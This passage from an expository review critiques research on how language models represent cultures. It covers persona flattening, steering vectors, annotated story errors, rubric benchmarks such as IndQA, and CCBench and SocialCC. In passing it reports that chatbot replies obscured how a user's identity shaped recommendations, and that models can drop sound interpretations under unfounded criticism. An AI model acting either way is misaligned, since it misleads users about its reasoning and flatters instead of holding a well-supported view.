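Their first test checks for misportrayal by finding the member's answer and the outsider's imitation most similar to each model answer, then comparing which is closer on average. They repeat this with five other measures of similarity. When asked what life is like for the group, all four models tended to portray nonbinary people, people with impaired vision and White people more as outsiders did than as members did. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 in the role of a person with impaired vision dwelt on being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

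Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often appears in text by people who are not blind. They found that using a name such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt often produced answers closer to those of Black participants than using the label "a Black man" did, though not in every model. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) likewise suggests that explicit labels may trigger more stereotypes than names.

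The second test measures flattening. Wang and colleagues took 100 answers per group and measured how many unusual phrases they contained, how far apart their embeddings were, how widely the embeddings spread overall, and how many points of a five-point scale they covered. The models varied less than people did on nearly every measure. GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points. Models asked to speak as nonbinary people often described the same difficulty with others ignoring their pronouns. In contrast, one human participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated".

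Making the model's word choice more random did not solve the problem. At a high randomness setting, GPT-4 produced more unusual phrases only because it had begun to write nonsense, and its answers still covered a narrower range than people's.

These models date from 2023, but loss of variety persists in some newer ones. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas and a personality questionnaire. They calculated how many answer options a population effectively uses:

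effective options = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each option)

If everyone picks the same option, the result is 1, and if they split evenly among five options, it is 5. One model, CoSER-Llama-8B, answered "3" 84% of the time and "1" or "5" the rest of the time. If those two were equally common, the result would be 1 / (0.84² + 0.08² + 0.08²), or about 1.4. Human participants averaged 3.69, and seven of the eight models scored lower.

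A model's answers can vary less than people's without stereotyping by group. Xiao and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in answers a single attribute explained. If that share is much higher in a model's answers than in people's, the model is treating members of a group as interchangeable. On moral questions, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation, so the low variety came from many personas giving similar answers, not from political stereotyping. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that pairs of groups that disagreed strongly in human data did not reliably disagree when models simulated them.

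In all these persona tests, the model speaks as a member of the group. A chatbot that advises a Turkish user isn't impersonating one, and it may show these faults less often or in another form. The measures can still be adapted to advice, provided that researchers collect a comparable range of human answers:

| Measure | False generalisation | Overused detail | Loss of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
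| Checking claims against a sound source | Yes | No | No |
| Exaggeration (Cheng and colleagues) | Only if it crowds out the topic | Only if it crowds out the topic | No |
| Masking local words (Bhatt and colleagues) | No | Yes, as a small set of markers | Partly, as repeated wording |
| Similarity of repeated replies (Veselovsky and colleagues) | No | Partly | Partly, without a human baseline |
| Closeness to members or outsiders (Wang and colleagues) | Partly | Partly | No |
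| Spread compared with people's answers (Wang and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |

### Steering a model without naming the country

Veselovsky and colleagues looked for a way to get local answers without the cost of an explicit prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The researchers recorded the activations for many questions with "I live in Turkey" in front and for the same questions without it. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

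steering vector = mean activations with the country − mean activations without it

While the model writes its reply, they add the vector to its activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

Steering Gemma 2 9B with vectors built from prompts in the local languages, without changing the user's prompt, raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 80%. Naming the country in the prompt raised it to 100%. On the CulturalBench questions, steering raised the share only from 75% to 77%, compared with 86% when the prompt named the country. Across the four sets of questions, steering recovered between about a sixth and two-thirds of the improvement from naming the country. A vector built only from questions about names also worked on the other sets, so it encodes more than a list of Turkish names.

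Steering preserved more variety than naming the country did. For Turkish, the similarity between replies was 0.396 with no country, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 with the country stated. GPT-4o also rated the steered replies less stereotyped in every language except French, and more faithful in every language except Turkish. The margins of error were as large as 0.10, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

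Some of the extra variety may come from answers about the wrong country, which a measure of variety would count in steering's favour. When the researchers steered an English request for a traditional dance towards Turkey, Gemma described the *dabke* and placed it in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. Steering towards Bangladesh produced *bharatanatyam*, from Tamil Nadu in India. A request for a local recipe, steered towards Russia, produced a borscht that Gemma labelled Ukrainian. These are only a few samples, but they suggest that the vector sometimes steers towards a region rather than a country.

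Khanuja and colleagues built more selective vectors with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, most of which stand for something recognisable, such as olive oil or Japanese government. They built each vector from the features that best predicted the country in short statements about 22 countries and regions. Two model judges compared the steered replies with ordinary replies to prompts that named the country. For the best version of Gemma 2 9B, the judges rated the steered reply more faithful in 48% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 24%. For rarity, meaning less common cultural content, the figures were 53% and 17%.

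The comparison somewhat favours steering, because Khanuja and colleagues chose each country's steering strength so that it would score higher on culture than the explicit prompt. Rarity also shows only whether a detail is overused, and an obscure custom can be as false a generalisation as a famous one. The researchers warn that too much steering could produce caricatures. For Egypt and Israel, steering alone did worse than naming the country, but combining the two did better than naming alone.

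A single vector may also be too crude for questions about values. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses one vector per country as a baseline and attributes the baseline's weak result to using one fixed direction for a target with six attributes.

### When the user wants local detail

Someone who mentions their country may want the typical details that these measures penalize. A person who asks for a Turkish recipe, for example, has little use for a dish chosen to be unpredictable. Bhatt and colleagues accept that a template can be the right choice for making a story more familiar to its readers while keeping its content.

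Some writers have complained of too little local character. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool, one writer wanted an older woman who was "kind of sassy", like many Central Asian women the writer knew, but the model kept making her bland. When the writer asked for a Muslim character, the model only added a generic Muslim name. Another writer found the tool's female characters stereotypically timid, quiet and domestic. Removing everything typical of a group would not have satisfied either writer.

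This is a good defence of common local detail in a single reply, but it doesn't justify false generalisations, since a user who wants a Turkish recipe still wants a correct one. It also has little bearing on loss of variety, which one user can hardly notice. If a thousand people ask for a story about a Turkish family, each may be happy with their story even if all the stories show the same kind of family.

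The defence also assumes that the user meant the country to affect the answer. Living in Turkey matters a great deal to a question about rental law but hardly at all to one about photosynthesis. People can also reveal their background by accident. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested chatbot recommendations for four American racial groups. The models made racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity deliberately or revealed it through implicit cues, and when users asked, the replies obscured the influence of identity. Kantharuban and colleagues want chatbots to disclose when identity has shaped a recommendation. Users could then keep the local version or, if they had mentioned their background only in passing, ask for something else.

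## Judging open answers by meaning and fit

The measures described so far mostly compare texts with one another, with an answer key or with a documented norm. To judge whether a particular answer suits a person, someone usually has to read it, and researchers have to decide what that reader should look for. Qadri and colleagues approached this by asking people in South Asian workshops what they noticed in AI-generated images. Later studies of written answers build on those workshops.

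### What people notice in images of their own culture

The 37 participants wrote their own prompts, which combined an identity with a local place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. Each person commented alone on the resulting images and then joined a four-hour group discussion. The researchers deliberately let the participants define a "good representation" and sorted their comments into five dimensions.

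Incorrectness is closest to ordinary accuracy. Sri Lanka has only one Lotus Tower, so an image of it is either right or wrong. The other four are harder to score. Missingness is the absence of things people expect to see, as when a Sri Lankan participant noticed that no image of the island showed a beach. Specificity is about whether details belong to the right group. One Pakistani participant thought the long dresses and hijabs in an image looked more Arab than Pakistani.

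Coherence means that the parts of an image belong together and fit local norms. An image of the Sinhalese new year had Tamil clothing and Chinese-looking lanterns. Another showed women wearing jewellery at a press club, and a participant objected that women go there to protest. The women, the jewellery and the building could each be accurate, so checking them separately would not reveal the problem. Connotation is what an image suggests about people. A Pakistani participant complained that every man shown had a beard, and pointed out that another man in the room didn't have one.

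Participants also disagreed about what the images should show. One thought women in a Pakistani bazaar should wear traditional clothes, because that is what people see there. Another replied that at least one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society". A third said officials would want flattering images of Pakistan, whereas the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles. More information about Pakistan would not settle the disagreement, because the participants were arguing about the purpose of the images.

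Qadri and colleagues call this approach thick evaluation and recommend that researchers develop their criteria together with the communities concerned. Discussion helps because people notice different things and fill gaps in one another's knowledge. A participant from Skardu described ten days of celebrations for the spring festival of Nauroz, including contests with eggs, while another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. But raters who have talked are no longer independent, so any later agreement may partly reflect the conversation. Having people comment alone first, as Qadri and colleagues did, records what each person thought before the discussion.

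Participants could not always explain their judgements. Some said only that an image had a certain "vibe" or "energy", which would be very hard to write into a scoring guide.

Qadri and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise to other places, and they leave open how to carry out thick evaluation of text. Missingness seems particularly hard to transfer to text. An image of a street has to show some kind of clothing and buildings, but a written reply, such as advice about an apology, can leave both out, often for good reason.

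### Marking errors in stories

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, used a similar approach for text. Nine people in three focus groups and 15 others in individual surveys read English stories that GPT-4 had set in their home regions of India or, in one case, Nepal. They highlighted whatever seemed wrong and explained why. The researchers grouped the comments into 18 codes and then into seven types of error:

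| Type | Example from a story | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya* | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a wedding | No single wedding would do this |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | A wedding in Kolkata has *rangoli* floor art | The local art is called *alpana* |
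| Factual error | A character visits a named market in Guntur | The market does not exist |
| Linguistic error | A character calls her aunt *phuphaji* | The word means an aunt's husband |
| Logical error | The conductor of a school bus hands out a ticket | School buses don't use tickets |

The last three are mostly thin errors, while clichés, oversimplifications and unlikely scenarios are thick ones. Cultural inaccuracies are in between. Noticing the *mundavalya*, for example, takes local knowledge, but anyone can check it once someone has pointed it out.

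For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages, all native speakers of the language they worked in. Each read five stories set in the place they knew best, some in English and some in their own language. The stories came from six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Annotators marked each problem, classified it and gave a reason. They made 2,925 marks, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one problem in 88% of the stories.

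Each of the 108 annotators read five of the 540 stories, so each story had only one reader. Bhagat and colleagues therefore could not measure how well annotators agreed, or tell whether a story drew many marks because it was bad or because its reader was strict. The instructions encouraged strictness by asking for comments on anything weird or out of place and noting that some categories were not necessarily errors.

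The 88% would probably change little even if readers disagreed a fair amount about the marks. If a second reader upheld each mark with a probability of one half, independently of the others, a story with five marks would still keep at least one 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). But this also shows that the figure is not very informative. A long story offers many chances for a mistake, so most stories will contain at least one even if mistakes are fairly rare.

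Stories in the nine languages with the least online text, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many marked errors as English stories, mainly because of linguistic errors. But they had fewer cultural inaccuracies, with 0.4 per story compared with 0.8 in English. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to those stories having fewer local items, such as foods, clothes and rituals. A total error count would combine poor grammar with cultural misunderstanding, and a model could score better by leaving out local detail.

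Bhagat and colleagues see both failures among the models. They suggest that Llama 3.3 70B tends to write generic stories, because it had the fewest marks per story (3.5) but also the fewest local items (46, compared with 87 for Gemini). But Llama's stories were probably just shorter, since both models averaged 2.1 local items per sentence. Gemma 3 fits the generic failure better, with 1.1 local items per sentence and few marks per sentence. Gemini did best overall, because its stories had the most local items and only 4.5% of those items were wrong.

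Annotators also rated how relatable each story was on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.25. The correlation between this rating and the number of marks was only −0.27, so the number of marks accounts for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in the ranking of stories by relatability. Some of the rest is noise, because each rating comes from one person. Still, readers may find a story with no marks quite foreign, or enjoy one that has several mistakes.

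### Knowing a fact and using it

To test whether the models had lacked the relevant facts, Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' marks into a quiz. One story placed a statue of Paona Brajabashi, a historical figure from Manipur, at the Polo Ground. The annotator commented that it stands at the Khongjom War Memorial, so the quiz question was where in Manipur the statue is. A GPT model drafted the questions, and 61 people checked them and rewrote or discarded the bad ones. This left 1,683 questions, 568 in English and the rest in 13 Indian languages.

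The six models that had written the stories correctly answered 76.9% of the English questions and 59.8% of the Indian-language questions. The results were almost the same (about 76% and 60%) when each model answered only the questions based on its own mistakes. The models could therefore often give the right fact when asked for it, even though they had got it wrong in a story.

Guessing explains little of this. In English, 165 questions were multiple choice and 80 were true or false. If a model with no knowledge guessed a third of the multiple-choice questions and half of the true-or-false questions correctly, it would score only about 17% overall.

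Chance could explain more. A model that gets a detail right nine times out of ten will occasionally get it wrong in a story. When the researchers turn that mistake into a quiz question, the model will answer it correctly nine times out of ten. This would look like a failure to use knowledge in stories, although the model is equally reliable in both settings. The average story had about 69 local items, so even a 5% error rate per item would produce three or four mistakes. Bhagat and colleagues could test this by having each model write the same story many times and counting how often the mistake returns.

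Unlike a request for a story, the quiz question also directs the model's attention to one detail. Miao and colleagues similarly found that models recognised a user's country but did not switch to its units of measurement. Whether the cause is chance or attention, more cultural facts would probably not fix most of the English mistakes. A second pass in which the model checks each local detail might work better, though the study did not try it. In Indian languages, where the models got about 40% of the questions wrong, missing knowledge is probably a larger part of the problem.

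Some of the questions test agreement with one annotator's interpretation rather than knowledge. For example, an annotator objected to a story in which a complex *kolam*, a South Indian floor drawing, showed that a woman was educated. The resulting question gives two sentences about *kolam* and asks which is the cliché. When two people checked the same question, they agreed 82% of the time on whether its answer was correct, but only 69% of the time on whether it had a single right answer. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement.

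### Asking a model for its reasons

A story shows how a model uses its knowledge, but a reader has to work out why it went wrong. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) asked for the reasoning directly. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, short descriptions of social situations from four datasets. In the thin version of the task, the model only judges whether the behaviour is acceptable. In the thick version, it also writes an explanation or gives advice, which GPT-5 scores against reference information.

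The scores are based on the dimensions from the image workshops, with one for each dataset:

| Score | Dataset | What the explanation has to do | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | NormAd: stories about manners in 75 countries | Include every essential part of the reference norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | SpecNorm: norms of ethnic, religious and regional groups | Give the group's own norm, not a broader one | 0.39–0.58 |
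| Connotation | CASA: requests involving cultural symbols | Explain what the symbol means and apply this to the case | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | CultureBank: people's accounts of cultural situations | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

It is not entirely clear what a coverage score of 0.55 means, because Vo and Koyejo describe the scores as continuous values from 0 to 1, but their instructions to GPT-5 require a "yes" or "no". If the scoring followed those instructions, 0.55 means that 55% of the explanations passed. An explanation fails if it omits any essential element, and the prompt allows only two to four sentences, so some low scores may be due to the length limit.

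The dimensions also changed in the move from images to text. In the workshops, an image was incoherent if it broke the norms of a place, as the jewellery at the press club did, whereas in CURE an explanation is incoherent if it fails to connect the persona, the situation and the norm. The Pakistani participant who objected to the beards was worried about how outsiders see Pakistanis, but the connotation score measures whether a model can explain a symbol. CURE's versions are reasonable things to test, but they leave out much of what the workshop participants cared about.

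Vo and Koyejo conclude that thin tests overestimate cultural competence, but their main comparison supports this only weakly. It uses two versions of F1. Micro F1 counts every item equally and here is the same as ordinary accuracy. Macro F1 averages the separate F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In SpecNorm, for example, the right answer is "yes" for 65% of the items, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 0.65. Its F1 would be 0.79 for "yes" and 0 for "no", giving a macro F1 of about 0.39.

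Micro F1 was higher in the thin version on most datasets, which fits the paper's conclusion. But macro F1, which gives proper weight to rare labels, was higher in the thick version (0.74 compared with 0.67), so by that measure the thin test underestimated the models. The two versions also set different tasks. For CASA and CultureBank, the thick prompt is a request for help with a situation rather than for a verdict on whether something is acceptable.

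The explanations give Vo and Koyejo a better argument. They report that models with 75% to 82% accuracy often gave poor reasons for their judgements, so a correct "yes" does not guarantee that a model can state the norm behind it. But they give only separate averages for judgements and explanations, so readers can't tell how many correct judgements came with a failed explanation.

They also say that scores varied less between cases in the thick version, and treat this as a sign that the test is more stable. Less variation could also mean that the test is worse at telling models apart. Repeating the test on the same models would help show which explanation is right.

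To check GPT-5's scoring, three trained annotators rated 400 of the responses. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.65 (for specificity) and 0.79 (for connotation), and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81. But the datasets cover more than 100 countries, and three people cannot have lived in all of them. They could compare an explanation with a written norm, but their agreement is weak evidence that the norm was right or that the explanation would make sense to someone from the country concerned.

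### Whether the dimensions are separate

Vo and Koyejo describe their four scores as independent skills, and recommend choosing models by their profile across them. If the skills are independent, a developer could use the profile to tell whether a model needs better facts or better reasoning. However, each score comes from only one dataset, so a model may do well on connotation and badly on coverage because the questions about symbols are easier than those about manners.

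The scores may reflect a common factor, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored lowest on both connotation and coherence, while Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o were among the best on both. Testing whether the four dimensions are independent would require scoring the same answers on all four.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) comes closer to such a test, though it uses different dimensions. Human evaluators assessed 1,415 open answers about the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. They rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of four dimensions: accuracy, richness of cultural representation, language, and practical appropriateness. The scores for accuracy and richness were almost identical.

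The study argues that this reflects the nature of cultural knowledge, because a detailed answer built on a false premise isn't truly rich. That is plausible for its questions, which each concern a specific, checkable feature of Igbo culture. Alternatively, evaluators may have formed a general impression of each answer and given it similar marks for everything. The study suggests testing this with answers that are accurate but sparse or elaborate but wrong. The plain and decorated apology replies from earlier would be good candidates. If evaluators still gave each reply matching scores for accuracy and richness, the rubric would not be measuring the two separately.

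### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric can also be specific to one question, like the marking scheme for an essay. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of this kind, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages on ten subjects, including food, law, literature and religion. The 261 Indian experts behind it include journalists, scholars, a chess grandmaster and a Telugu screenwriter. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, and gave each criterion a number of points according to its importance. A model judge then checks which criteria an answer meets:

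score = points for the criteria met / total points available

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, reproduces a sample question in Bengali without its criteria. It is about the novel *Dandak Theke Marichjhanpi* and concerns Dandakaranya, a region of central India where the government resettled refugees from East Bengal. The question has three parts: how the author portrays the lives of lower-caste men and women after resettlement, whether the resettlement resulted from official indifference, and how the refugees adapted to the new landscape. The following criteria are invented, to show how the scoring works:

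| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the lives of both men and women, using episodes from the novel | 4 | No |
| Takes a position on official indifference and supports it from the novel | 3 | No |
| Explains how the refugees adapted to the landscape | 2 | Yes |
| Does not invent characters or events | 1 | Yes |

An answer that scores 3 out of 10 might be a fluent essay on the general hardships of refugees. A rater looking only for false statements would pass it, but a rubric can also detect omissions, because its criteria can require what a generic answer lacks. This is a major advantage over knowledge tests with one-word answers.

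The experts also do the cultural interpretation in advance, so the model judge doesn't need to know the novel well. But the rubric then depends heavily on how they read the novel. A good interpretation that none of them anticipated gets no points, and changing the weights can change which of two answers scores higher. Peer review, which OpenAI used, makes eccentric criteria less likely but cannot make a contested reading neutral.

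IndQA includes English translations so that people who don't read the original languages can audit it, but the translation of the sample question omits a detail. In Bengali, the last part is about how the refugees adapted to the changed environment. The English version does not mention refugees and asks only about a "relation with the new natural landscapes". An auditor who read only the English might consider a criterion about the refugees unfair.

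OpenAI warns against comparing scores between languages because each language has its own questions. It kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for improvement but may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against other companies' models.

IndQA's criteria are about the subject of the question, so they barely test whether an answer suits the person asking. Advice on an apology would need different criteria for a user in a formal Tokyo office than for the one in Toronto, even if both typed the same opening message.

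Evaluators can score some aspects of fit the same way for every answer. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) uses a rubric for text in Indian languages written in the Latin alphabet, as many people write them in chats. Native speakers score each answer on ten dimensions, for a total of up to 12 points. An answer with 11 or 12 points has a suitable register, casual for a chat and formal for advice, and sounds composed in the language rather than translated from English. Evaluators would make minor edits before using an answer with 8 to 10 points, and would not use one with 7 or fewer.

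These bands connect the score to a practical decision, which makes it much easier to interpret than a bare average of 0.55. They would also identify an answer that is correct but sounds translated. One weakness is that the evaluators saw a reference score from Claude Opus 4.8 for calibration, which may have influenced them even though they were instructed to score every response from scratch.

### Scoring the quality of an interpretation

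Rubrics work best when experts can list what a good answer contains. That is difficult when several incompatible answers are good. In September 2026, Hershcovich and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate such cases that distinguishes agreeing with a reading from finding it well supported. They want to measure what they call interpretive depth, which is how well a model explains what an expression means in its context, supports this with evidence, considers alternatives and responds to criticism.

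Under their proposal, literary scholars would make three separate judgements about each response. They would first look for identifiable errors, such as an invented quotation. They would then assess how well the response connects accurate evidence to its interpretation and how fairly it treats other readings. Finally, each scholar would say how plausible they find the interpretation, and any disagreements would stay on record instead of being averaged.

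Suppose a model's answer interprets the new Jerusalem comparison in Karen Blixen's story as a sign of the old woman's approaching death rather than a gentle joke. If the answer cites a nonexistent biblical passage, it fails the first judgement. If it identifies the right passage in Revelation but never mentions her failing health, it has found the allusion but hasn't supported the reading. A scholar who prefers the comic interpretation could still give the answer high marks for support if it used the story well and acknowledged the humour.

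How scholars record plausibility depends on whether the readings exclude each other. If two readings cannot both be true, a scholar could divide 100% between them. The gentle comedy and the references to death can coexist, so each would get its own rating. Making them share 100% would make the scholars appear to disagree when they don't.

The last part of the evaluation tests how the model responds to criticism. A scholar might tell the model that a quotation is wrong, or that a later scene contradicts its reading, and then assess the revision. A good revision changes the claims that depended on the faulty evidence and keeps the rest. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that models can be too compliant and abandon a sound interpretation whenever someone questions it. The scholars would therefore also need to raise some unfounded objections to see whether the model defends a sound reading.

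A model may also have learned published commentary on a famous story, so Hershcovich and colleagues recommend including less familiar works. They warn against a rigid template for answers, which could reward length and obedience. A convincing explanation doesn't show how the model reached its interpretation, so the scores can apply only to the reasons it gives.

The proposal is untested. It would also be expensive, because every response needs specialists who know the work and its period, and the test of criticism requires them to reply. It applies less directly to cultural advice than to literature, since a story gives everyone the same text to cite, while much of the evidence about an apology is known only to the user. A model could still list the facts its advice depends on, such as the colleague's rank, and explain how the advice would change if those facts were wrong.

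## Testing whether a model adapts to the person in conversation

Rubrics such as IndQA's score one reply to one message, so they can take little account of who is asking. In a longer conversation, a user may mention that they are fasting or that they make their own medical decisions, and an evaluator can check whether the model's later advice reflects this.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that people follow some of their culture's norms and reject others, so a model that correctly identifies a user's culture still has to work out which norms matter to that user. Its benchmark, CCBench-Health, applies this idea to medical advice for simulated people from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese.

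### From values to a checklist

The norms come from Mosaica, a collection of health profiles that culture experts compiled over months of interviews with communities. A language model extracted norms from each profile and linked each norm to the values behind it. The researchers checked the results by hand. The Afghan profile produced 13 norms and nine values.

The researchers then created ten personas per culture by randomly giving each value a score of +1 (the persona holds it) or −1 (the persona does not). A persona's position on a norm is an average:

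position on a norm = sum of the scores of its values / number of its values

The persona follows the norm if the result is positive, avoids it if the result is negative, and is neutral if the result is zero. The example below uses real norms from the Afghan profile but an invented persona. She is religious (+1) but rejects family duty, respect for authority, and politeness and harmony (−1 each).

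| Norm | Scores of its values | Average | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasts during Ramadan | Religion +1 | +1 | Follow |
| Defers to a male relative on decisions | Family duty −1, religion +1 | 0 | Neutral |
| Hesitates to ask questions or disagree | Authority −1, politeness −1 | −1 | Avoid |
| Sees health as being able to perform family duties | Family duty −1 | −1 | Avoid |

GPT-5.2 wrote 18 conversations between each persona and an AI assistant. Fifteen started from the opening message of a real chatbot conversation and three from a question about health or daily life. Personas could mention practices such as eating halal food, but the researchers removed statements such as "I am from" followed by a country. The persona's style had to reflect norms about communication. For example, one persona often says "yes" to show they are listening, not that they agree.

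The tested model receives these conversations and then one of 52 health questions from online forums. There are 3,120 combinations of persona and question. For every norm the persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how the advice should reflect it. GPT-5.2 also decides which of these recommendations a reply meets.

Suppose the Afghan woman asks how to take her new blood pressure tablets. Her checklist might require the reply to fit the doses around her fast, present the benefits in terms of her own health rather than her family's needs, and invite her to question the advice. The reply "Take one tablet with breakfast, and ask your doctor if you have any concerns" fails the first item but could easily pass the other two, even though it would suit almost anyone.

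The checklist has no item about involving her husband because her persona is labeled neutral on that norm. But a religious woman who rejects family duty may have strong views on whether her husband should come to her appointments. The average Afghan persona is neutral on 6.2 of the 13 norms, so the test leaves out nearly half of them, including cases where a person's values conflict and guessing from their culture is especially risky.

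### Credit for saying nothing

The follow rate is the share of checklist items a model meets for norms that personas follow, and the avoid rate is the same share for norms they avoid. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, just as F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

With the conversations, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.065 and an avoid rate of 0.517, so its score was 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517), or 0.115. The researchers also tested it with no information about the persona, with an instruction to look for cultural cues in the conversations, and with the persona's norms stated outright:

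| Information given to GPT-5.2 | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.035 | 0.473 | 0.036 |
| Conversations | 0.065 | 0.517 | 0.115 |
| Conversations and instruction to look for cues | 0.103 | 0.525 | 0.172 |
| Persona's norms | 0.222 | 0.509 | 0.309 |

GPT-5.2 met 47% of the avoid items without any information about the persona, so generic answers were enough to meet that many. Giving it the conversations raised this rate by only about four points. Llama's avoid rate was slightly higher without the conversations (39.7%) than with them (37.9%).

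Varadarajan and colleagues describe the avoid rate as a measure of resistance to stereotypes. But a model can score well by never mentioning anyone's culture, so the avoid rate means little without the follow rate and the result when the question is asked alone.

The harmonic mean deals with much of this problem. A model that gives generic answers has a low follow rate, and one that assumes every Afghan user follows every Afghan norm has a low avoid rate. With a follow rate of 0.9 and an avoid rate of 0.05, the second model would score only 0.09. But when one rate is very low, the other hardly matters. Even a perfect avoid rate would have raised GPT-5.2's score with the conversations from 0.115 to only 0.122.

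Models adapted less well to personas who followed more of their culture's norms. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute this to a Western default. They may be right, but the credit given to generic answers could also explain it. Any generic answer would produce the same pattern, because it tends to meet the avoid items and miss the follow items.

Stating the norms outright raised GPT-5.2's score only to 0.309, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.318. Trouble picking up hints therefore cannot explain most of the low scores. The models may be poor at using what they know about a person, as Miao and colleagues found with units of measurement.

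The checklists may also require too much. The average Chinese persona follows or avoids nearly 16 norms, which can include avoiding appointments on dates containing a 4 and reluctance to donate organs. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 considered relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but covering all 16 would probably make a reply about a rash worse. Without scores for human answers, it is hard to know how a good doctor would score. Miao and colleagues do have a human baseline, in which people playing the chatbot used the right units more than 85% of the time for users from a country the players had lived in, but only about 75% for American users mixed in as a control.

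Stating the norms made some models perform worse. DeepSeek-R1's avoid rate fell from 0.460 with the conversations to 0.277 with the norms stated, below its rate with only the question (0.382). Perhaps mentioning a norm leads a model to accommodate it even when the prompt says that the person rejects it.

### Problems with the CCBench scores

In the question-only condition, the published scores for all five models are lower than the formula gives from their published rates. GPT-5.2's rates of 0.035 and 0.473 give 0.065, but its published score is 0.036. All the scores in the other three conditions match the formula. The researchers may have calculated the question-only scores separately for each persona or culture and then averaged them, which tends to give a lower result. According to the published figures, the conversations more than triple GPT-5.2's score, but if 0.065 is the correct starting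 point, they raise it by only about three-quarters.

The list of models is also inconsistent. The experiment's description includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the results have DeepSeek-R1 in its place and no Claude model, so they don't show how well Claude adapts.

The judge, GPT-5.2, is a more serious weakness. Two annotators who assessed 50 replies agreed with each other 74% of the time, while GPT-5.2 agreed with them 64% and 62% of the time. Some of this agreement, which Varadarajan and colleagues call moderate to high, is due to chance. If the annotators and GPT-5.2 each passed 30% of items, close to GPT-5.2's overall rate with the conversations, any two of them would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Kappa would then be about 0.38 between the two annotators but only 0.10 to 0.14 between GPT-5.2 and each of them.

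Such errors matter most for the follow rate because it is so low. If the judge wrongly passed 3% of the failed items, that could account for most of the 0.035 that GPT-5.2 scored without any information. GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and checklists used to test it, so its lead over the other models in the conversation condition is weak evidence that it adapts better.

The personas are synthetic too, and their values were assigned at random, so some may combine values that hardly anyone holds at once. GPT-5.2 also wrote their conversations to reveal their norms, whereas a real user may discuss homework and holiday plans for months without showing how they make medical decisions.

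### Noticing a problem without being told

The tested model gives advice in CCBench, but in *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) it plays a character who has to notice a cultural problem during a conversation. *SocialCC* has 3,060 scenarios involving 60 countries. In one, Jim from Thailand and Sasha from Morocco are planning work with Mary, a Dutch colleague who is not present. The tested model plays Sasha, and another model plays Jim and deliberately creates the problem.

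Jim first suggests working on 27 April, which is King's Day in the Netherlands. Sasha gets a point for awareness if she objects without prompting. Jim then hints that the date might be special, and Sasha gets a point for knowledge if she can say why. Finally, Jim suggests overtime, which conflicts with the importance Dutch people place on leisure. Sasha gets another point for recognising this value, and her behaviour receives a score from 0 to 3:

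| | Avoids conflict | Causes conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves her goal | 3 | 1 |
| Does not achieve her goal | 2 | 0 |

GPT-4o scored highest of the 14 models on knowledge of customs and holidays (0.61), but only 0.45 on awareness. It often had the relevant knowledge but did not raise the problem until Jim gave a hint. GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower on knowledge (0.58) but much higher on awareness (0.69).

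Llama 3.1 70B also scored higher for awareness (0.68) than for knowledge (0.53). Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can detect a risk without knowledge of the local custom. For example, it may avoid chrysanthemums in the Netherlands because they are associated with death in China, without having learned that they are associated with mourning in the Netherlands too. SocialCC cannot distinguish this useful caution from objecting to everything, because every scenario contains a conflict. Scenarios with a harmless date or bunch of flowers would show how often models raise false alarms.

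The average behaviour scores are misleading. About half of GPT-4o's conversations scored 1 and the other half 3, so it nearly always achieved its goal but caused a conflict about half the time. Its average was 1.98, close to the score of 2 given for respecting other people's culture but giving up its own goal, yet only 0.13% of its conversations scored 2.

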